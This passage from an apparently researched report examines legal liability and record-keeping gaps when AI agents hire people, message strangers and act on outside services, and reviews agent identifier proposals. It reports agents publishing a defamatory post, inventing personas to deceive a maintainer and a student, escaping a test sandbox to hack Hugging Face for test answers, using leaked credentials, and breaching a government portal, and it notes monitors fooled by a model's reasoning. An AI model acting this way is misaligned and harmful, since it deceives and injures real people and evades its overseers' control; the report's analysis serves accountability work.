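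The evidence from 2026 shows that an agent can hire a person cheaply and that people will accept odd or dubious jobs, but it gives little support to the idea that agents already hire people on a large scale.

### Who is responsible when the worker is innocent?

Splitting a job can also weaken legal responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this problem mainly under UK law. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge. A worker who performs one lawful-looking errand in a criminal plan lacks that state of mind. Lawyers call such a worker an "innocent agent" (here, a person and not an AI). In an old case the paper cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison, ate part of the apple and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, because responsibility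 passed from the innocent agent to the person who had planned the crime.

Tracing a crime back through an AI agent may not lead to a guilty person. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and returns weeks later to find that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired workers who registered the company and ran the meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may have thought the business was legitimate. The agent planned everything, but a court can't convict it because the law does not treat it as a person. JURIST raises the same difficulty in civil cases, where liability often depends on what the defendant should have foreseen. It adds that the worker's contract is also uncertain, because an unpaid worker may not know whether to sue the agent's developer, the account owner or the marketplace.

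To show how wide the liability gap is, Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and concludes that in nine of the 20 outcomes the party is not liable. That count overstates the problem, because five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which is never liable under current law. A victim needs at least one liable person, and in Krook's scenarios there is none mainly when the workers are innocent and the user either meant no harm or can't be found.

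Krook acknowledges that existing law covers many of the other cases. A user who knowingly sets a crime in motion is liable as if they had committed it, no matter how many workers are involved. If the agent commits a bigger crime of the same kind, the user may be liable for that too if they foresaw the possibility. Workers who suspect something is wrong and avoid asking may not count as innocent. Negligence depends on what an ordinary person would have foreseen, so users will also find it harder to claim surprise as stories of misbehaving agents become widely known.

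Krook suggests strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users who were honestly and reasonably surprised by what their agent did. Krook compares this to the rule in England that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does, but admits that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, so its user would have had no reason to consider it dangerous. Krook would also extend strict liability to workers where the risks are common knowledge. That seems harder to justify, because the worker usually knows less about the plan than anyone else involved, and a person earning $10 for a photograph is in no position to investigate the customer.

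Even where the law is clear, someone has to prove what each person knew. The best evidence of a user's intention is the request to the agent, which the provider may have deleted, and the best evidence of a worker's knowledge may be in a private chat. Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for courts ordering companies to preserve chat logs, but an order can't recover a log that has already been deleted. Without the log, a court may be unable to tell whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them. If the user has also hidden their identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

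## What goes unseen when an agent writes to people?

The directory company's agent could email the hardware shop's owner itself instead of paying a worker $15 to do it. The provider would then have a better record, because it would have the exact words that reached the owner, and no worker could add a lie about the city council. But the provider would still know little about what the owner did after reading the email.

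### The record of a message

When an agent sends an email, the tool call records the whole message, but the result usually confirms only that a mail server has accepted it for delivery. If the address doesn't exist, a failure notice may arrive minutes or days later, and it enters the transcript only if the agent checks its mailbox again. If a spam filter catches the message, the sender often gets no notice.

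The owner's reply to the email enters the transcript if the agent is still running to read it. If he instead phones the directory company or warns other shopkeepers in a group chat, the transcript doesn't show it. It also doesn't show whether he forwards the email. He might send it to his nephew, who looks after the shop's website, to ask whether it is genuine. The nephew's answer then determines what happens, and neither the provider nor the directory company knows that he exists.

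Some mail programs let senders request a read receipt, but the reader may refuse to send one. Marketing emails often contain an invisible image that alerts the sender when it loads, but some mail services load images automatically, so the alert may come before anyone has opened the message. Even a reliable signal would show only that the recipient had opened the message, and collecting it would mean tracking strangers who never agreed to deal with an agent.

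The provider knows even less about the audience of a public post. The transcript contains the post's text and the page's address, but no list of readers. The person most affected may be the one the post is about, who might never see it.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

If the owner never answers the email, the transcript doesn't show what happened. The email may be in his spam folder, or he may have read it and thought it needed no reply, taken it for a fraud, or believed it and acted on it.

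Replies can mislead too, because the people who write back may differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent emails 1,000 shops and wrongly tells them that a new law requires them to display their opening hours outside. Two hundred owners believe it and buy a sign, another hundred realise it is wrong, and the rest never read the email. Half of those who spotted the mistake write back to correct it, but only ten of the believers reply, because they have nothing to ask. The agent therefore receives 60 replies, of which 50 are corrections. Anyone judging by the transcript would think that five in six readers had noticed the mistake, when in fact twice as many had believed the claim as had rejected it.

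One good correction is enough to show that the law doesn't exist, and the agent could then write to all the shops again. But the replies can't show how many owners bought a sign. The problem is worst with deliberate deception, because a reader who is completely fooled has no reason to complain.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how far the effects of one post can spread. Matplotlib is a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. Contributors propose changes to it as "pull requests" on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, and volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. Willison (2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request for a small task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it, and the agent behind the account responded with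 a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

Shambaugh was almost certain to see the post, because it was linked in the discussion of the change he had just rejected. Its effect on other people was harder to follow. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the person under attack. Whatever the true share, the agent's transcript would contain none of those comments unless the agent looked for them.

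Ars Technica then covered the dispute and published quotations from Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. He suspects that the reporters used a chatbot that invented them when it couldn't open his site, which blocks AI programs from copying its text. Part of the damage therefore came through a second AI system that other people were using for their own purposes, and even a complete transcript of the first agent's run would not have covered it. Shambaugh also lost a great deal of privacy by speaking out, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

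Anyone could connect the post to the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun on both GitHub and its blog, but the name did not lead to a person. Days later nobody had claimed the agent, and Shambaugh hoped someone would chart the times of its GitHub activity for clues about how it operated. In mid-February, its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised and claimed neither to have commissioned the post nor to have read it before publication. The public learned about the operator only because the operator chose to write, and still did not know the operator's name.

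The provider of the model that drafted the post probably received enough to recognise a personal attack on a named individual, but it may not have received a record of the events that led up to it. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later account on the Longterm Wiki, the operator switched between models from several providers, and no single company had the full picture. One provider might have handled the code and another the blog post. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The post was public during that time, so the operator could have found it by checking the agent's blog, without a better record of the agent's activity.

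A full transcript might settle what caused the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a "soul" document describing its personality, which both the operator and the agent can edit. According to Shambaugh, the operator may have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in that document, or the agent may have arrived at the attack from general instructions to have opinions and be resourceful. He thinks the difference matters little, because either way one person with many agents could harass thousands of people and remain untraceable.

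That is persuasive to the people attacked, but the difference would matter more to a court deciding whether the operator was liable, or to a developer trying to prevent a repeat. They would need the operator's instructions and the successive versions of the soul document to establish it. Shambaugh had plenty of evidence of the effect but almost none of the cause, while a provider usually has far more evidence of the cause than of the effect.

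### Many reasonable messages

The agent's first message, the pull request, offered a small improvement that the project had publicly asked for, and nothing in it was hostile. But the agent's operator may not have known that Shambaugh meant the task for a beginner to learn from. He had spent more time describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself. A contribution from an agent defeats that purpose, however good the code. In this instance no beginner lost much, because the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

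The demand on the volunteers' time is a more lasting problem. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching matplotlib, some submitted by agents and some copied in by people. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in each new contribution, partly to limit the work of reviewing them. If a maintainer needs 20 minutes to read a submission, test it and explain a refusal, 30 submissions a week take ten hours. As with the repeated calls to the shop owner, no single transcript would show this burden, and a courteous refusal might look like encouragement to try again.

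A provider could count how often its agents write to the same address or project without judging the content of the messages, but it would miss text that people paste from a chatbot into their own accounts. It would also have to choose a limit, which is difficult because a company with a large support department can handle a volume of mail that would overwhelm a volunteer, and the transcripts rarely show which kind of recipient the agent is writing to.

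Recipients may protect themselves by reading less. A maintainer who stops answering strangers also turns away human newcomers, including the beginners the task was written for. These newcomers may never find out that agents were the reason, and they don't appear in any agent's transcript.

### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far better records than anyone in the matplotlib case. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment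 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and used made-up identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the change while looking for projects that would improve his CV, and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that two users replied with detailed reasons why nothing was wrong, and that the agent controlled both accounts. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, but he checked his suspicions with the Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the change.

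Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, and he learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him. A label identifying the sender as an AI would have corrected his mistake, but an agent posing as two people was unlikely to attach one. If he had reported the accounts to GitHub at the time, his report would have been about two people who didn't exist.

AISI identified the sender by starting from its own systems. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The researchers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised actions had begun on July 25, so evidence had been accumulating for up to three days in transcripts that nobody was checking live. AISI acknowledges that live monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

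The transcript was enough to detect the misconduct. It probably contained an outsider's complaint, because the agent must have read Demir's warning to answer it. A monitor that only looked for alarmed replies might have found the problem, and so might someone who matched public posts to AISI's runs.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This is plausible, since inventing people to deceive a maintainer looks nothing like ordinary work. However, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, warn that a monitor might clear the messages if it accepted the model's reasoning, which often described the real people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise. They note that Anthropic's analysis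 of a separate incident found that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour there because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

To test whether Mythos 5 would abandon the attack, the investigators took a summary of the agent's work up to the attack, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment. It went on with the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

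They also asked the model directly about the same situations. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. A monitor might therefore learn more by questioning a separate copy of the model than by trusting the agent's reasoning as it works. With fewer additions, though, the separate answers were usually wrong too. A monitor would be safer assuming that anyone an agent can reach over the open internet is real.

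The transcript did not record Demir's self-doubt or the time he spent checking his suspicions. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had interacted with. That covers people whose accounts appear in the record, but someone who read the discussion without commenting and concluded that Demir was wrong would be much harder to find.

In August, AISI reported that its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. By October, AISI (2026) had stated that no such harm occurred. Transcripts alone could not justify this stronger claim, though further enquiries may.

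AISI has also searched its older tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. Such a search can reveal forgotten messages to outsiders and would give AISI a list of people to contact.

For one set of messages, AISI could also see what the readers did. An agent had left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the notes and used what it had left. The first agent's transcript could not include this if its run had already ended, but AISI was also running the later agents and could read their transcripts. If strangers had been running them, AISI might have concluded that nobody had read the notes.

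## What goes unseen when an agent acts on outside services?

A worker's visit or a reader's reaction may leave no record anywhere, but an order on a website almost always does, because the seller needs one to deliver the goods and collect the money. Published files and changed settings usually leave records too. But the provider has one part of the record and the outside service has another, and often neither part alone is enough to show what the agent did and why.

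### A request on one side, a change on the other

Suppose the hardware shop's owner asks his own agent to order ten tins of white paint from a wholesaler. The agent signs in to the wholesaler's website with his password, fills the basket and presses "Confirm". The site then displays "Thank you, we have received your order." The agent's provider has the owner's request, the pages the agent read, its clicks and the confirmation message, while the wholesaler has the order, the account, the delivery address and the time.

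Now suppose the wholesaler repeats every new order monthly unless the customer turns this off on a separate settings page. The agent never opens that page, so the transcript is the same as it would be for a single order. The wholesaler's database contains a monthly order, but the wholesaler doesn't know that the owner wanted only one delivery of ten tins. Many shops buy paint every month, so the order doesn't look like a mistake.

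The agent could narrow the gap by opening the order history before it finishes, and a monitor could check that agents do this. But the agent would see only what the site shows its customers at that moment. If a clerk at the wholesaler later substitutes cream for white, the transcript will still list the order as white.

A transcript can also be wrong about what the agent is connected to. Willison (2026) describes a hacking exercise that Irregular, a security testing company, ran with OpenAI models. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the model broke into the real website. A monitor that trusted the exercise's instructions would have taken this for a permitted attack on a fictional target. The site's owner might have found the intrusion in the logs, but would have had no reason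 to think it was part of a test.

### Whose login?

The wholesaler's log shows that the owner's account placed the order. An hour later the owner changes the delivery address himself, and the log records the change under the same account. The wholesaler can't tell from the account name which action was the agent's, and the provider doesn't know about the new address. If the paint goes to the wrong place, the owner may blame the agent in good faith.

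Comparing timestamps can help show who placed an order. If the agent pressed "Confirm" at 14:03:10 and the wholesaler's system created the order a second later, the agent almost certainly placed it. But both companies must have kept their logs, and somebody must ask for them. The evidence is weaker if the owner had the site open in another window. Giving the agent its own login would distinguish its orders from the owner's, if the wholesaler allows it.

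Sometimes an agent uses a stranger's login. People accidentally publish passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that software uses in place of a password), and an agent that finds one can use it, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly in 2026. The outside service's log then points to someone who has nothing to do with the agent.

### Effects that outlast the run

The shop's owner discovers the repeat order when a second delivery arrives, a month after the agent finished. The damage is small because the wholesaler can cancel the order once the owner complains. A published file is harder to take back. If the owner asks the agent to share his trade prices with one builder, and it creates a link that anyone can open, competitors may copy the list over the following weeks. The hosting service can count the downloads, but it has no record that the owner meant the file for one person.

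A changed setting is especially easy to overlook, because a single tool call can affect thousands of later events. Suppose the agent sets the owner's mailbox to forward invoices to his accountant but writes the rule so broadly that it would also forward letters from the owner's doctor. The mail service is correctly following a rule that came from the owner's account. A monitor looking for harm on the day of the run would find none, because the service hasn't forwarded any letters yet.

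A provider could have its agents end each run with a list of lasting changes for the user to check. The list would probably include the public link and the forwarding rule, which both appear in the transcript, but not the monthly paint order, because the agent never learned about it.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts shared AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

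| Date | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test; they advise that it need not stop | |
| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal server; staff take it offline, and tests resume on July 7 | |
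| July 11–13 | Unaware that its agents are inside Hugging Face | Agents break in over a weekend; staff detect and shut out the intruder within days |
| July 16 | | Discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement; does not know which model is responsible |
| July 17 | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| July 19 | An alert about its own systems starts an investigation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | |
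| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | Discloses its role publicly | |

By July 16, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it knew very little about the system's origin. It suggested that the system might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an open model with no restrictions. The agents were actually running on an unreleased OpenAI research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

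skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a temporary machine for running programs. Even this much detail was unusual, and a wholesaler with a puzzling order would not normally obtain anything like it.

The agents' purpose was easier to find in OpenAI's records than in Hugging Face's, because OpenAI had set the test and could read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's only clue was which data the agents reached. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to cybersecurity challenges and their solutions. That fits an attempt to cheat on a test, but a criminal looking for hacking techniques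 might have taken the same files.

The two companies connected their investigations partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, and only then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The shared credentials showed only that the companies might be investigating the same incident, since two intruders can steal the same credentials. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation: the network name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, and an account with an outside storage company where OpenAI had found the agents' files. That account belonged to a third party whose credentials had leaked, so the storage company's records would have pointed to the wrong person.

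No shared trace identifier linked the two companies' records, so people had to compare what they had found, and they could have done so earlier. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a possible victim. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, asking whether OpenAI's own agents might be involved could have saved three days. The public disclosure also listed no addresses or accounts for other companies to check against their logs. Publishing such a list can alert an attacker and expose innocent account holders, but Hugging Face could have sent it privately to the main AI companies.

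The three days mattered because Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running by ending the tests. On July 19, agents using another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on an OpenAI server and used it to regain administrator access there. OpenAI ended the tests after that day's alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several earlier signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The June alert is the most telling, because staff traced the activity to the right test and still let it continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board even after the July 5 alert. The company had the relevant records, so it could have stopped the tests before July 11 without any outside logs.

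OpenAI's report, released on August 26, also revealed earlier contact with Hugging Face. On May 13, an agent in a training run had used a leaked Hugging Face token to look for a file missing from its task. On May 26, other agents found six leaked tokens and used them to create a repository (a storage area for files) on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the intrusion Hugging Face disclosed in July. The earlier contact still shows how the split record can hide a less noticeable event. A request with a valid token would probably look to Hugging Face like a request from the token's owner, and OpenAI published its account of the May 13 search 105 days after it happened.

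### OpenAI noticed before the Australian government

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes totals on its use through a statistics portal. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model had trouble getting the figures, broke into the portal and retrieved files that were not public. The portal holds no individual medical records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any elsewhere.

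Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach. The Cyprus Mail reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI didn't notice it either until the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review older activity.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by August 12. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to August 11. At 2.42am on September 10, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message during a daily check the following afternoon, a Friday.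 They began testing the reported weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, the same day. The public learned of the breach on September 24.

| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Access (June 18) to OpenAI's discovery (August 11) | 54 days | Monitoring of the model's actions during training; detection by the portal |
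| Discovery to email (September 10) | 30 days | An early warning before OpenAI had finished its review |
| Email to first reading (September 11) | About 36 hours | A call to the agency's security staff; more frequent checks of the mailbox |
| First reading to referral (September 15) | 4 days | Weekend work; an immediate referral before the tests were complete |

The first two stages add up to the 84 days cited in most news reports. That count starts from the American date, June 18, though it was already June 19 in Australia when the model got in.

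The public mailbox drew much of the criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI should have telephoned someone, but the mailbox accounts for only a day and a half of the 89 days between the access and the referral. OpenAI delayed the response far more by waiting a month after its discovery.

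OpenAI conceded at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). In early September the company had said that the AI industry lacked standards for when and how to report such events, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* recounts. Its own reporting framework, published on September 16, puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track". Describing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps other attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the organisation that has to fix it.

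A provider can have the whole transcript and still report it incorrectly, as OpenAI may have done in its warning. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Later that month, the company said the model had retrieved credentials along with internal files and statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The two statements may define "credentials" differently, or OpenAI may have found more when it looked again. The difference matters to Services Australia, which needs to know whether to replace any passwords.

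Answering other questions required the agency's own records. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI could give the agency the details, but only the agency could check whether the file was still there and whether anything else had changed.

The provider also may not know whether an action was allowed. OpenAI's review found activity on the websites of three other Australian agencies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, at first described these interactions as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to query a reporting system. The transcript shows that the system answered the query, but OpenAI couldn't say how far the information should have been accessible,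 because that depended on the department's access policies.

### Why nine days in one case and 84 in the other

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials nine days after the intrusion began, but contacted Services Australia 84 days after the model accessed its Medicare portal. Hugging Face heard sooner mainly because it had already detected an attack. The agents had taken thousands of actions on its systems and stolen working credentials, and the company had software that looked for unusual combinations of signals. The Medicare portal was an old system that mostly provided public statistics, and the model's access apparently disrupted nothing.

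Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who had attacked them, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn the attack's source and motive. Services Australia didn't know it had anything to repair. Once OpenAI told it where to look, its staff confirmed the weakness within two working days of starting their tests. Even a short, incomplete message in August could have been useful.

Outside services are most likely to notice conspicuous, damaging intrusions, so providers need to be most alert to the less noticeable ones. The known cases can't show how often both the service and the provider miss an incident, because a case becomes known only when somebody notices it. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a search prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, and it might never have looked otherwise.

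### What OpenAI's product safeguards would have caught

OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests without its product safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later tried those safeguards on the same kind of task, and reports that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. A second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since added to its research systems would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

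These results make a repeat of the same intrusion through an OpenAI product much less likely, although OpenAI tested the safeguards after it knew what had gone wrong. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses that failure more directly than another detector would.

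The experiments also provide less evidence about the Medicare case, because a question about spending on skin medicines contains nothing that a filter for dangerous requests should block. A monitor would have had a better chance later in the run, when the model began reading source code and running commands on a government server.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents without making the agents wait for the result. The system can stop a conversation, but by then the agent may already have sent a payment or published a file. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

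### From tests to ordinary use

Some causes of the two incidents were specific to training and testing. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face case to be highly persistent, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. A customer's agent will sometimes face an impossible task too, but normally with more safeguards and less time to keep trying.

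In other ways, ordinary use is harder to investigate. OpenAI was the provider and the user in these runs, so it knew what it had asked for and could search its own records without reading a customer's data. It found the Medicare access 54 days after it happened. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and no monitor had flagged it at the time, OpenAI would probably have deleted the log by then under its usual 30-day limit. The customer might still have a copy, but would need a reason to check it.

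Most everyday errors are also harder for outside services to notice than a break-in. Hugging Face's software could detect an intruder because intruders behave differently from customers. The agent that orders paint behaves like a customer, with the right password and a valid card. The wholesaler's security team has no reason to investigate, and the provider's monitor sees a polite exchange. The owner has the best chance of finding the mistake, when the second delivery arrives.

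## Can an identifier link an action on one platform to the agent behind it?

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and did not know whose agents had caused them. The paint wholesaler has an order from the shop owner's account and can't tell whether he or his agent placed it. An agent identifier could help with both problems. It is information attached to an agent's actions that lets others see that an agent is involved, and sometimes which agent it is and whom it is acting for.

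### A model, a service or a single run

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with a particular user and interaction history. The identifier would work much like a tail number, which identifies one particular aircraft rather than a type such as the Boeing 747, and lets people look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

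In the shopfront errand, the marketplace would learn almost nothing from the model's name, because millions of runs share it. An identifier for the instance would point to the run in which the directory company asked about the hardware shop, and the owner needs that run if he complains. Instances of the same model can also behave differently, because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

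The proposed ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the instance, such as the company that runs it, its past incidents, or the other instances it has created. Suppose a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates hundreds more that each write to one person. If every message carried an ID linked to the original instance, an investigator could trace any message back to that instance.

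Deciding where an instance begins and ends is harder when agents create other agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what a website needs to know about a subagent that another agent created for part of a task. A provider that can't link a customer's API requests into sessions can't number the instances, so the business that built the agent would have to number its own runs.

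Somebody also has to decide who can read the ID. An outside service could receive it in the data sent with a request, and another agent could receive it in any message. Auditors and regulators might obtain it later from records. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding some attributes from some readers, so that a government authority could read the user's name while the marketplace could not, although anyone who learns the name can pass it on.

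An ID can make a person accountable without showing their name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. In the matplotlib dispute, the name MJ Rathbun linked the agent's actions on two platforms, but without a registry it did not lead to the agent's operator.

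### What an agent card adds

A website that recognises an agent still needs to know whom to contact about it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a small public file, called an agent card, in which the company behind an agent describes it. The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, why it collects data, how many requests to expect, and whether it acts at a user's request or on its own. It can also contain the keys that sites need to check the agent's signatures.

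A card could give the wholesaler an address to write to about a puzzling order, but the draft makes every field optional and accepts a card with only one. The company also writes its own card, so it can give a false purpose. The same card can serve every user of the agent, so its purpose field would not help explain why one agent ordered ten tins of paint one afternoon. This version of the draft expired on November 27, 2026.

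### Why an ordinary access token is not enough

Websites already recognise returning software by its access token. When the directory company's agent signs in to the marketplace, the marketplace gives it a token and records which account the token belongs to. If the agent then signs in to the wholesaler, it gets a different token. The tokens are unrelated, so the marketplace and the wholesaler could compare their complete lists and find no match. The only parties that might have both tokens are the provider, the company that built the agent, and the user.

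The agent can't safely show the wholesaler its marketplace token either. Most tokens work for anyone who has the string, so the wholesaler could then act on the marketplace as the directory company. Even on a single site, a token usually identifies a user or a device, as Chan and colleagues point out. Two agents working for the same user may therefore look identical to the site.

Agents can also announce a name with each request, but any program can announce any name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a similar problem with network addresses. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may have a history from earlier customers. An agent could share a secret password with each website, but that is impractical for more than a few websites.

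### Checking a signed request

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft describes a method, known as Web Bot Auth, that replaces the announced name with a digital signature. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, is developing the draft. The method has four steps.

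1. The provider creates two matching keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature.
2. The provider publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
3. When an agent sends a request, the provider's software signs parts of it, including at least the name of the receiving site and the directory's address. It also adds the time of signing and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours later.
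4. The receiving site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.

A successful check shows that someone with a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. If the directory is on OpenAI's website, the wholesaler can be fairly confident that the request came through OpenAI and knows whom to ask about it. The draft states that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

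A website can still attribute a request to the wrong source if it stores keys by number alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in its own directory and the website stores it. The attacker could then sign a request with that key but give OpenAI's directory address. The website would find a matching key in storage, accept the signature and record the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the website never contacted its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

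The simplest valid signature covers the site's name but not the page or the contents of an order. If the owner's agent signs an order for ten tins this way, then until the signature expires, it would also be valid for an order of a hundred. In a dispute, the wholesaler could show that the agent had contacted it that day, but not what the agent had ordered. The draft lets agents also sign a short code computed from the contents, but doesn't require it because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Websites should probably require it for payments and changes to settings.

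Finally, the signature identifies a directory of keys, not a particular run of the agent. If Meta signed every Muse request with keys from one directory, a shop would get the same identifier for all of Muse's users. The draft allows a provider to sign extra information, so the provider could add a run number that only it can interpret. The shop could then quote that number in a complaint, and the provider could use it to find the right transcript if it still had one.

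### What a delegation credential adds

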